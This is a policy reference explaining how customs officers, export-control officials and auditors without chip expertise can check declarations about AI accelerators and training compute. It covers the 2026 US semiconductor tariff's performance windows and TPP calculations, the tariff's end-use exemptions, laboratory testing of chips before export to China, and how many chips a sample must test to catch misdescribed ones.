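# Verifying AI compute and hardware declarations without specialist technical expertise

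## What is declared about AI hardware and training, and who checks it

Companies make formal statements about artificial intelligence (AI) hardware and how it is used. An importer tells customs what is in a crate, an exporter tells a licensing agency who is buying a shipment of chips, and a borrower lists its chips for a lender. A developer may have to tell a regulator how much computation it used to train a model. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which states would make such declarations to one another. Many of the people who receive these statements trained in customs law, accounting or general inspection, not chip engineering, and they can readily check only some parts of a declaration.

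A short declaration such as "1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, installed at this address, used for this model" makes at least six separate claims. Two of them, the chips' configuration and who uses them, are only implied.

| Claim | In the example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every chip is an H200 | Some are an older or slower type |
| Number | There are 1,000 | 900 arrived, or 1,400 did |
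| Configuration | Unspoken; probably eight chips to a server, with a network between the servers | The chips are still in crates, or sit in machines with no fast link |
| Location | All are at the address | Some left after the company filed its papers |
| User | Unspoken; presumably the company that signed | Another company controls or rents them |
| Training compute | The chips did the computation for the named model | They also trained a different model, or the named model had further training elsewhere |

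One check seldom settles more than one or two of these. Counting the chips does not show who is using them, and a company register can show who owns the site but not what is inside it.

### Chips, servers and computing power

The H200 is an AI accelerator, a chip designed to do the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed to draw images on screens. Operators install them in AI servers, machines that hold several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling. Nvidia's *DGX H200* server holds eight H200s and draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers and could draw close to 1.3 megawatts, excluding cooling for the building. Nvidia lists the version with the older H100 chip at 36 centimetres high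 and up to 130 kilograms. If the H200 version weighs about the same, the declared equipment would weigh up to about 16 tonnes. A cluster is a set of servers connected by a fast network so that they can work on one model together.

The name H200 covers more than one configuration. Nvidia sells the chip as a module, in servers of four or eight, and as a card for air-cooled machines. The card's peak speed is about 16% lower in the 16-bit number format common in training. An inspector who expects 125 eight-chip servers and finds 250 four-chip servers may still be looking at an honest declaration, since both add up to 1,000 chips.

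Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. At 4.8 terabytes per second, the H200 could read its 141-gigabyte memory in about three hundredths of a second. Bandwidth matters because a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia advertises the H200 as having 1.4 times the bandwidth and nearly twice the memory of the H100, within the same power profile. Nvidia's maximum for an eight-chip server is 10.2 kilowatts with either chip, so an inspector with only a power meter would struggle to tell a room of H200s from a room of H100s.

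A FLOP is a floating-point operation, for instance one addition or one multiplication. FLOP counts the operations done, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can do them, so the two stand to each other as distance does to speed. In Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, a guide to a server board that carries these chips, the H200's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is 990 teraFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second. A thousand of them reach 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so in a month the cluster could do at most

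9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s × 2.6 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In practice the cluster would do much less, because chips wait for data and for one another. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A checker can calculate the cluster's peak rate from the number of chips and their data sheet. Total processing performance, a measure used in US export controls, is a peak rate weighted by the bit length of the numbers being processed. The total compute used also depends on how long the chips ran and how busy they were, neither of which a visitor who arrives afterwards can see.

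### Who receives the declarations

Customs officers are the first to see the hardware, or at least its paperwork. In a 2024 vacancy notice for import specialists, U.S. Customs and Border Protection described the work as screening entry documents, verifying tariff classifications and appraising goods. Recruits attend seven weeks of training. They need no engineering background and can qualify with a year's experience of applying import rules or of gathering and weighing evidence. The notice lists ten centres, including one in Los Angeles dedicated to electronics.

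Customs can send a product to a laboratory when visual inspection and documents don't establish what it is. According to *Customs laboratories* (2015), an article in the World Customs Organization's magazine, WCO News, laboratory staff combine chemical analysis with knowledge of customs rules and can, for example, distinguish natural honey from a substitute made with glucose syrup. Chemists made up 71% of the laboratory staff at U.S. Customs and Border Protection, according to its 2017 figures. Their skills are of little use for measuring a chip's memory bandwidth, so customs may not have a similar laboratory check for AI accelerators.

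Export-control agencies often receive technical conclusions reached by others. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, receives a classification number that determines whether a shipment needs a licence. Exporters can ask the manufacturer for the number, match the product's technical specifications to the control list themselves, or apply to BIS for a ruling. BIS is asked to decide the technical question only when an exporter applies for a ruling.

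Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divides the checks that follow classification into those on location, user and use. She observes that, as of July 2026, a small budget and outdated technology hampered BIS's existing checks, and she therefore looks to the private sector for help. Before a sale, suppliers can search corporate filings for hidden owners and compare a customer's declared use with its actual line of business. Compliance staff can do both without knowing how a chip works. Avellar does not recommend the ownership search for monitoring after the sale.

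Financial auditors encounter accelerators as assets on a balance sheet. In the United States, their rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, divides a company's accounts into assertions, much as the table above divides the H200 declaration. These include that the assets exist, that the list of them is complete, that their values are appropriate and that the company holds the rights to them. A lender that takes accelerators as security for a loan also wants to know whether they exist and who owns them, and its staff are trained to judge credit and collateral.

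AI regulators are involved when a law bases duties on the amount of compute used in training. They have the hardest checking task because the figure describes a past event inside a company's computers. Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspectors of AI developers, who might read code and training records, would need specialised expertise in AI.

These recipients have to guard against different kinds of false declaration. An importer who faces a tariff on fast chips gains by describing them as slow, a borrower gains by listing more chips than it has, and a state under a treaty limit gains by listing fewer. A check that detects overstatement can fail to detect understatement, so the PCAOB tells auditors to consider which of the two a procedure tests for.

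### Three levels of expertise

The three levels below are this reference's own sorting and not an official scale.

Reading, counting and comparing records takes care and access but no knowledge of chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI chips could carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would catalogue on site and match to the declared inventory. Inspectors can also check whether the declared numbers add up. If a site declares 1,000 chips in servers that hold eight each, there should be 125 servers, not 120. An inspector can do all of this with a list and a torch, provided somebody opens the machines or the labels are legible from outside.

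At the level of tool use, a specialist builds an instrument that gives a plain result, and a non-specialist runs it. One method in Avellar's guide measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known places. Signals take time to travel, so a quick answer limits how far away the chip can be, and software could report whether the declared address is possible. The official doesn't need to understand the timing, but must trust the tool's designer and know what to do when the result is unclear.

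Specialists are needed to judge technical evidence, for example to decide whether someone has tampered with a chip or whether the records of a training run are genuine. The records may be in perfect order and still describe a run that never took place, and only someone who knows what real runs look like could suspect this.

Nuclear inspection covers a comparable range. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens part of this work to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a facility's books with what the state has reported, then confirm that the material is present. They count and weigh items, take readings with radiation detectors, and send samples to laboratories for destructive analysis. An AI inspectorate could divide its labour in a similar way. The analogy is weaker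 for evidence that exists only as data, because a computer's owner may be able to edit its logs, which is not possible with the radioactivity of a sample.

PCAOB's *AS 1210* governs how auditors use outside specialists, people with skill in a field other than accounting or auditing, for questions beyond the auditors' own training. PCAOB treats information technology as a specialised area of auditing, not as an outside field. Identifying an accelerator could plausibly count as either.

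### Consistent declarations and true ones

A declaration can match every other record and still be wrong about the hardware. Suppose the invoice, packing list, customs entry and asset register all show 1,000 H200s. If a clerk filled in all four from one purchase order, they amount to only one piece of evidence. The PCAOB warns auditors that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and it ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. A list of serial numbers obtained directly from the manufacturer would be stronger evidence than any of the four records.

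Inspecting a site in person is better still, but it has limits that auditors know well. An observation covers only the moment it is made, and people may behave differently when they are watched. Chips seen at an address one day can be moved the next, and a company that expects a visit can fill its racks with dummy servers. Auditors do not have to be experts in authenticating documents either, but they must follow up any sign that a document is not genuine.

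Companies can also make false declarations by mistake. Nvidia's table lists the H200's 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, double the figure in the calculation above, with a footnote mark beside the number format. Lenovo Press prints both values and explains that the higher one applies only with "structural sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern. A company that copied the higher number into a declaration could double its stated compute by accident, though another could use that number deliberately to impress a lender.

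A wrong figure looks the same to the checker whether it comes from fraud or error. Under PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a misstatement is fraud if the act behind it was intentional, though auditors do not make the legal finding of fraud. US customs law distinguishes more degrees of fault. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for fraud, gross negligence, and negligence* covers material false statements and omissions at each of those three degrees, with an exception for clerical errors and mistakes of fact.

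Comparing records is much better at catching mistakes than fraud. Someone who makes a mistake in one record has usually left the others alone, so a comparison has a good chance of exposing it, but someone who sets out to deceive has good reason to make the records match. A non-specialist who finds no discrepancy has therefore mainly ruled out mistakes.

### Hardware that nobody declared

Suppose a company owns 1,400 chips but declares only 1,000. An inspector could confirm the address and every declared serial number and model name, and still miss the other 400. Auditors would say the declaration passes on existence, because the listed chips are real, but fails on completeness, because the list leaves some out. An inspector can test existence by looking for each item on the list. Testing completeness means checking the list against evidence the company did not select, such as delivery records,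 the manufacturer's sales records or the chips found in the building.

IAEA nuclear safeguards historically began by checking whether a state's initial report was correct. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its Board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). Completeness is still harder to verify. According to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, inspectors cannot deal with it effectively in all circumstances unless the state cooperates closely.

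Wasil and colleagues list several ways to search for AI hardware without the owner's help. Infrared satellite images can show heat, a large cluster draws a conspicuous amount of power, and customs data may show more accelerators entering a region than its declared sites could need. Banks could flag unusual purchases, and insiders could come forward. Customs and bank staff could do a fair share of this work, since it involves comparing records on a large scale, but interpreting infrared images requires a specialist. Owners could counter each method by using shell companies, underground sites, locally made or older chips, or many small sites instead of one large one. The searches are most likely to catch large violations.

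A company can also hide how it uses machines that inspectors can see. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised training runs as a separate violation from unauthorised data centres. Such a run could take place on accelerators that an inspector has already counted and found in order, so counting them again would not reveal it. The researchers suggest that chips keep activity logs for inspectors to analyse, but note that doctoring the logs is a way to evade this check.

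## A customs tariff defined by chip performance

Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged an extra 25% duty on certain AI accelerators and on machines that contain them. President Trump imposed it in Proclamation 11002, published with its annex in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president act against imports that threaten national security. Customs officers usually determine a duty from what a product is or what it is made of. This duty also depends on the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, neither of which is visible on the goods.

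The goods must first fall under provision 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 of the US tariff schedule. Gastelum (2026) explains in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a customs broker's guide for importers, that these provisions cover data processing units and the parts and accessories of data processing machines. They do not include the heading for integrated circuits, so this "semiconductor tariff" does not cover anything that enters as a plain semiconductor. Sorting goods among these provisions is ordinary customs work.

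All three provisions require the product to be or contain a logic chip (one that processes data instead of storing it) whose performance figures fall within one of two ranges.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First window | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 GB/s |
| Second window | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 GB/s |

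The duty applies only if both figures fall in the same window. The windows have upper limits, so newer, faster chips that exceed them incur no extra duty. An importer can therefore escape the duty by overstating a chip's speed as well as by understating it.

The proclamation names neither a chip nor China, but White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* infers that the tariff is meant for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips bound for Chinese buyers. It bases this on the performance thresholds, the exemptions and an export rule of the same week, which requires such chips to pass a test in the United States before they go to China. Importers would pay the 25% tariff when chips made abroad entered the country for testing. Trump had earlier said that the United States would take a 25% fee on these sales.

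### Calculating TPP

The annex defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). By industry convention this counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Data sheets normally follow the same convention, so the calculation becomes

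TPP = data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Many chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and weighting by bit length cancels this out. In the annex's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's number formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

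For the H200, the 16-bit speed of 990 teraFLOP/s that Lenovo Press lists gives

990 × 16 = 15,840.

The H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, or 4,800 GB/s. Both figures fall in the first window, so the H200 is subject to the duty unless an exemption applies.

The older H100 has the same peak arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP, 15,840. Its memory is slower, at about 3,400 GB/s, well below the 4,500 GB/s that the first window requires. Someone who checked only the TPP would wrongly charge the 25% tariff on it.

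The usual published figures for the MI325X are 1,307 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 6,000 GB/s. That gives a TPP of 1,307 × 16 = 20,912, inside the second window, which admits only 16-bit speeds between 1,300 and about 1,319 teraFLOP/s. If a brochure rounds the speed to 1.3 petaFLOP/s (1,300 teraFLOP/s), the TPP comes out at exactly 20,800. The rule requires *more than* 20,800, so no tariff appears to be due.

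### Dense and sparse speeds

The mistake a layman is most likely to make is to use the doubled "sparse" speed on Nvidia's data sheet, 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H200, instead of the dense speed, at which the chip skips nothing. A clerk who does so gets

1,979 × 16 = 31,664.

This is far above both windows. The clerk would conclude that the tariff does not cover the H200, and the government would lose $25,000 on a $100,000 shipment.

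The annex requires the dense figure, but only in the last sentence of a long definition. According to an earlier sentence, the importer should assume the highest speed the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" (presumably a slip for "manual or brochure"). A reader who stops there will probably pick the sparse figure in good faith.

At least two other mistakes also put the H200 above the windows and so save the importer money. Someone who sees the 2 in the formula may double a data-sheet speed that already includes it. Someone with an eight-chip server may add the chips together and get 126,720, although the rule adds up only the processing units on one chip. These mistakes make no difference for an H100, because its memory bandwidth puts it outside the windows anyway.

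The brochure rule is much easier for a non-specialist to apply because the legal test uses the manufacturer's claimed speed, so nobody has to measure how fast the chip runs. Once the officer has identified the chip in the crate and found the right line of the data sheet, they only have to multiply the figures.

### A lookup table

Someone with technical training could do that multiplication once for each product and send every port a table of the results. For the chips discussed here, the table would look like this:

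| Product | Dense 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 module | 990 | 15,840 | 4,800 | In the first window |
| H200 card | About 830 | About 13,300 | 4,800 | Apparently outside: TPP too low |
| H100 module | 990 | 15,840 | About 3,400 | Outside: bandwidth too low |
| MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | 6,000 | In the second window |

The H100 and MI325X speeds are the commonly quoted ones, and a working table would need the manufacturer's current data sheet behind every row.

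The H200 has two rows because the card is slower than the module. Based on its own figures, the card falls below 14,000 and would be free of duty. But the rule refers to the highest speed claimed for "the integrated circuit", and customs could argue that the card should be assessed on the module's figure because both carry the same chip. A customs ruling could settle this. Until then, an officer can't decide the duty from "H200" on an invoice and needs the part number.

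Gastelum notes that a commercial invoice will not show a chip's TPP or bandwidth, which come from the manufacturer's specifications. But if the invoice gives a full part number, an officer can look it up in the table and compare the result with the heading the importer chose. This check would catch importers who used the sparse speed by mistake or carelessly copied last year's entry. It would take a few minutes and require no knowledge of chips. If a part number is missing from the table, the officer should refer it to a specialist, since the officer cannot tell whether the table is out of date or the product is exempt.

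An officer who opens the box can check the goods against the paperwork by reading the labels, counting the accelerators and seeing whether they are cards or modules. A server may hold four accelerators instead of eight, or none. The officer still can't see a chip's TPP or memory bandwidth. H100 and H200 modules look much alike, so the officer has to rely on the label to tell them apart, and a dishonest seller can put a false label on a GPU.

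Deciding which boxes to open is harder. White & Case point out that everyone importing under the three provisions must declare whether the goods meet the criteria, including companies importing ordinary computer parts. Customs would therefore have to find any false claim that a part is outside the windows among a great many true ones. An accelerator costs far more than most computer parts of its size, so customs might narrow the search by checking these claims for unusually expensive items before sending anyone to the warehouse.

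The annex already seems to cover some whole servers, although *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) treats servers as something a later, wider tariff might cover. The annex applies to any article in the three provisions that contains a qualifying chip, and it has no rule for separating the chips' value from the rest of the machine. If this reading is right, the tariff on a $300,000 server with H200 modules would be $75,000.

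### Exemptions that depend on use

Goods that do not owe the duty still need a tariff heading. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), the agency's guidance for importers, assigns 9903.79.01 to goods that owe the 25% duty and lists eight headings with no extra duty. The right-hand column of the table below lists suggested records that an inspector could ask to see, which the guidance does not mention.

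| Heading | Claim | Records that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.02 | The goods do not meet the technical parameters | Manufacturer's specification sheet |
| 9903.79.03 | For use in a US data centre | Power contract, building plans, delivery address |
| 9903.79.04 | For repairs or replacements in the United States | Repair order, serial number of the failed unit |
| 9903.79.05 | For research and development in the United States | Project plan and budget |
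| 9903.79.06 | For use by startups in the United States | Company accounts |
| 9903.79.07 | For consumer electronics outside data centres, such as gaming, workstations and cars | Product plans, sales records |
| 9903.79.08 | For civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots | Customer contract |
| 9903.79.09 | For the US public sector | Government contract |

The first of the eight is a claim about the product and can be checked against a lookup table. The other seven are about what will happen to the product after it leaves the port. Two identical H200 servers can arrive on the same aircraft, one bound for an American data centre and the other for a test bench and then China, and opening them would not show which is which.

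The data-centre exemption covers only large facilities, because the annex defines a US data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work. About 78,000 H200s would draw that much before cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips. A crate of eight chips is not evidence that such a facility exists, and the facility may be unfinished when the crate arrives. An officer without engineering training could still read a power contract and see whether it was for 110 megawatts or 60. It would be harder to establish that all of the load is new and dedicated to AI.

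A 60-megawatt data centre would not qualify. The consumer and industrial exemptions exclude data centres, so a large company running a medium-sized one would have to claim an exemption for research, repairs or public-sector work, or pay the tariff. The tariff's wording seems to cover some chips that stay in the United States, although White & Case write that it applies only to chips that go on to China after testing, and that may well be the intention. The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain, and the government may deal with such cases that way.

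Some of the other claims are easier to check. A startup, for instance, is defined as an "emerging growth company" under US securities law, a test that depends largely on annual revenue and is familiar to any financial auditor. The definition of research and development is much looser. It includes any "systematic, intensive study directed toward greater knowledge", which a company training an AI model could plausibly claim to be doing. An inspector could confirm that the company has a research project without being able to tell whether these particular chips will be used for it.

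If the tariff is aimed at re-exports, the most useful check may be for customs to compare the serial numbers of chips that entered under an exemption with those on export papers months later. A chip imported for an American data centre that left for China soon afterwards would need an explanation. Clerks could make this comparison if both import and export papers recorded serial numbers, but the customs guidance does not require importers to record them.

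### How importers support a claim

According to White & Case, the instructions do not specify how importers should substantiate a claimed end use. The firm contrasts this with the older tariff exceptions for farm machinery, for which customs requires importers to keep and submit documents on the actual use. The proclamation allowed for a similar requirement by directing the Commerce Secretary to decide whether the tariff needed end-use certifications and to publish any changes in the Federal Register.

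In the meantime, customs brokers have made their own forms. One of these, Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), has fields for a description of the goods, a product number and a tariff number. The importer ticks one box if the goods owe the duty and another if they "either do not meet the technical parameters" or are otherwise exempt, then writes in the heading that applies. The form has no space for the TPP, the bandwidth or the address of a data centre. Someone at the company signs that the information is true to the best of their knowledge.

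An importer can sign a declaration covering a single shipment or a whole year. An annual declaration works for a product's specifications, which are unlikely to change during the year. It works less well for claims about how the product will be used, because the same company may send one batch to its data centre and sell the next.

Gastelum also advises keeping the specification sheet in the customs file and having the person who decides how the goods will be used sign a statement specific to the shipment and dated before entry. In her experience, companies do the classification work because somebody is responsible for it, but the evidence of use goes missing because the people who know the use do not file customs entries. She writes for a firm that sells help with such paperwork, but the division of labour she describes sounds realistic. A signed statement also gives an auditor a name and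 a date to follow up, though it is still only the importer's word.

There appear to be no published customs rulings on the new headings, and it is unclear whether the agency has penalised anyone under them. The general penalties for false statements to customs still apply. If White & Case are right about the tariff's target, customs may have had few shipments to dispute in its first half-year. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. A month later, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) described limited deliveries.

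### Changes since January 2026

According to Gastelum, the 25% rate and all nine headings were unchanged in early August. The exemption for data centres was the least certain part. The proclamation had required the Commerce Secretary to update the president by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to modify the tariff. Stan wrote on 27 August that this update was still unpublished. The president may have received it by then, since the proclamation did not require it to be published.

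Ending the exemption could be expensive for anyone building data centres. Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, that it would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs, though the association has an obvious interest in a high estimate. The change would make part of a customs officer's job easier, because officers could decide more of these entries from the part number, without needing to know whether a building would draw 100 megawatts.

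A wider tariff might depend on where a company produces rather than on how its chips perform. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was drafting a "targeted" policy that would exempt companies producing in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Officials would then have to check what a company makes and where, which is closer to auditing than to chip engineering.

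In November the administration proposed separate tariffs, under another trade law, on goods from more than a dozen economies. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that chips and servers would be exempt, although technology imports from China would face an additional tariff of up to 10%. For those goods an officer would have to establish the country of origin as well as the model. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027.

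## Laboratory tests of chips before export to China

On the day the tariff took effect, the United States also changed the terms for selling the same chips to China. A customs officer can rely on the manufacturer's brochure to apply the tariff, but an export licence requires an independent laboratory to test the chips, and an official receives a certificate with the result.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a "presumption of denial", under which BIS expected to refuse these sales. BIS now reviews sales to buyers in China or Macau case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter certifies that a list of other conditions is met. Both limits are ceilings, unlike the tariff's windows. The H200 is well below both, while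 the MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Security may not be the only reason for routing chips through the United States. Mint's *Nvidia AI chips to undergo unusual U.S. security review before export*, a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, notes that the US Constitution forbids export taxes, and this route lets the government charge an import duty instead.

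### What the laboratory measures

The exporter declares the chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, peak power use, and the capacity of the memory packaged with it. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data can move over all the chip's external connections, with both directions added together. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch, presumably to prevent the sale of upgraded chips under an old name.

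The laboratory must confirm that the first four figures are "at or below" what the exporter declared. It doesn't have to confirm the fifth, power use, although that is probably the easiest to measure. The rule doesn't prescribe test methods, so the last column of the table below gives ordinary engineering methods.

| Quantity | Limit in the rule | H200 | How a laboratory could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
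| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,840 | Time large multiplications in each number format, then compare with the chip's design |
| Memory bandwidth | Below 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | Time the reading and writing of large blocks of data |
| Interconnect bandwidth | None | About 1,030 GB/s | Send data over every link at once, in both directions |
| Packaged memory | None | 141 GB | Fill the memory with a known pattern and read it back |

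The interconnect figure adds the usual published speeds of Nvidia's chip-to-chip links (900 GB/s) and of the connection to the host machine (128 GB/s).

An engineer who programs GPUs could run all four tests with existing software. The card version of the H200 fits an ordinary server, while the module version needs a special board. The laboratory would need the power supply and cooling of a small data centre to run a full eight-chip server.

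Interpreting the results takes more skill than running the tests. A timed test shows that a chip can go at least so fast, but the rule asks whether it can go any faster than declared. Real programs often reach only 70 or 80% of a chip's peak speed. An honest H200 might therefore manage 750 teraFLOP/s, and the laboratory would have to work out the peak from the design. On the commonly published figures, the H200 has 528 units for this arithmetic, each of which does 512 multiply-accumulate steps per tick of a 1.83 GHz clock:

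528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 990 teraFLOP/s.

An engineer can measure a chip's clock speed, but the number of working units is harder to establish without the manufacturer's documents or software. The laboratory therefore depends partly on the company whose claims it is checking. For the MI325X, it would almost certainly have to use the clock speed and number of units to calculate the chip's speed, because a timing error of half a percent could change the result. The chip qualifies only if its 16-bit speed is below 1,312.5 teraFLOP/s, and its published speed is 1,307.

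A seller could also slow a chip down for the test and restore its speed later. Nvidia once limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and in 2021 it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one of them. To rule this out, the laboratory would need someone who understands how the chip's limits are enforced, not just a technician with a test script.

### Who may run the tests

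The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, may control the laboratory. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, or gain from the export beyond its testing fee. It must also have the expertise to check the declared figures.

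In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes such laboratories as free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers. The binding text sets a narrower requirement and seems to allow a laboratory that does a great deal of other work for Nvidia. The exporter also appears to choose the laboratory and presumably pays it, which would create the same conflict of interest that financial auditors have with the companies that hire them. The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, a Reuters report, gives a price of around $27,000 per H200, so a laboratory that rejected a batch of 10,000 would hold up a sale worth about $270 million.

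The rule contains no procedure for accrediting laboratories in advance. The exporter gives BIS the laboratory's name and address, and BIS can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. If BIS does so, each exporter using that laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter tells BIS it has chosen another. This gives exporters a reason to avoid a laboratory that BIS distrusts, but not to pick the strictest one.

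### What is left for the official

BIS can approve a licence before the chips are tested, provided the exporter commits to submitting the certificate before they leave the country. A careful official could check the certificate in a few minutes without knowing how to measure memory bandwidth. They would compare its four figures with those in the application, check the first two against the limits, and confirm that the laboratory is the one the exporter named and that BIS has not revoked its qualification.

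The certificate describes the chips that reached the laboratory, so someone still has to check that the same chips are leaving the country. The rule does not require serial numbers on the certificate or seals on the crates. A laboratory could provide both, but it would have to list the serial number of every chip in the batch, not only those it tested. An officer at the airport could then check the seals, count the modules and compare some serial numbers with the list. These checks require no technical training, but they fail if someone has moved the labels to other chips.

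An official should also check the certificate's date and quantity. The rule calls for a review of every shipment, so a certificate for 5,000 chips tested in March is no evidence about another 5,000 that arrive in June.

### How many chips to test

The laboratory does not have to test every chip. BIS allows a representative sample, chosen by the laboratory, but sets no sample size. Suppose that a share *f* of the batch is misdescribed and the laboratory tests *n* chips at random. Each test has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest chip, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one misdescribed chip is therefore

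1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are misdescribed, testing 59 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). If the share is smaller, the same chance requires many more tests.

| Share misdescribed | Number in a batch of 10,000 | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

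Once a batch is large, its exact size hardly affects the chance of detection. The formula slightly understates this chance because it is based on returning each tested chip to the batch before drawing the next. If 50 of 1,000 chips are misdescribed, 59 tests have a 95.6% chance of finding at least one, compared with the 95.2% given by the formula.

The formula applies only if every chip is equally likely to be chosen. This isn't the case if the exporter chooses which crates to bring out, or if a technician takes the chips nearest the door. Drawing serial numbers at random from the full list would solve this, and a non-specialist could do or watch the drawing.

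It also assumes that the laboratory picks chips one at a time. H200 modules often come on boards of eight. If misdescribed chips fill whole boards, a laboratory that tests eight boards has made only eight draws, even though it has tested 64 chips, which is more than 59. Its chance of finding any misdescribed chips at *f* = 5% is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

The chance of finding a misdescribed chip depends on how reliably the tests identify one. If they identify only 80% of the misdescribed chips tested, the chance of finding at least one with 59 tests falls to about 91%. For chips slowed down by software, the identification rate could be close to zero, and a larger sample would then help little.

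A clean result means that the laboratory would probably have noticed if 5% or more of the chips had been misdescribed. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the whole batch is correctly described. If 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 were misdescribed, 59 tests would miss all of them more often than not.

An officer at the airport can use the same formula to decide how many serial numbers to check against the laboratory's list. Checking 59 randomly chosen chips would give a 95% chance of noticing that someone had replaced 5% of the shipment, provided the replacements carried different numbers.

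### Conditions that a chip test cannot settle

The test covers only one part of what the exporter certifies. The table lists the main conditions, but the suggested evidence and checkers are not in the rule.

| Condition | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip has the declared speed, memory and links | Laboratory test | Specialist |
| China and Macau receive at most half as much of the product as US customers | Sales records | Auditor |
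| US orders suffer no delay, and no factory capacity moves away from US customers | Order books, manufacturing contracts | Auditor, with advice on chip production |
| No military use or user | Ownership records, contracts, intelligence | Investigator who reads Chinese |
| The buyer screens its own customers | Written procedures, records of refusals | Compliance reviewer |
| The exporter has listed remote users in China, Russia and six other places | Cloud accounts and payment records | Compliance reviewer, with technical help |
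| Trained models do not go to undisclosed users | Very little that an outsider can see | Specialist, with access to the buyer's systems |
| The site is physically secure | A visit | General inspector |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the four quantities that the rule names all concern performance.

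Remote users are hard to screen. A Chinese cloud company can buy 1,000 chips and rent them out over the internet, and the renters' names will not appear on any shipping document. The exporter has to get the list of intended users from the buyer or another party to the deal, so BIS receives secondhand claims about customers who may change the following month. In the Reuters report, Saif Khan, a former White House official, predicted that the administration would have trouble enforcing the screening requirement.

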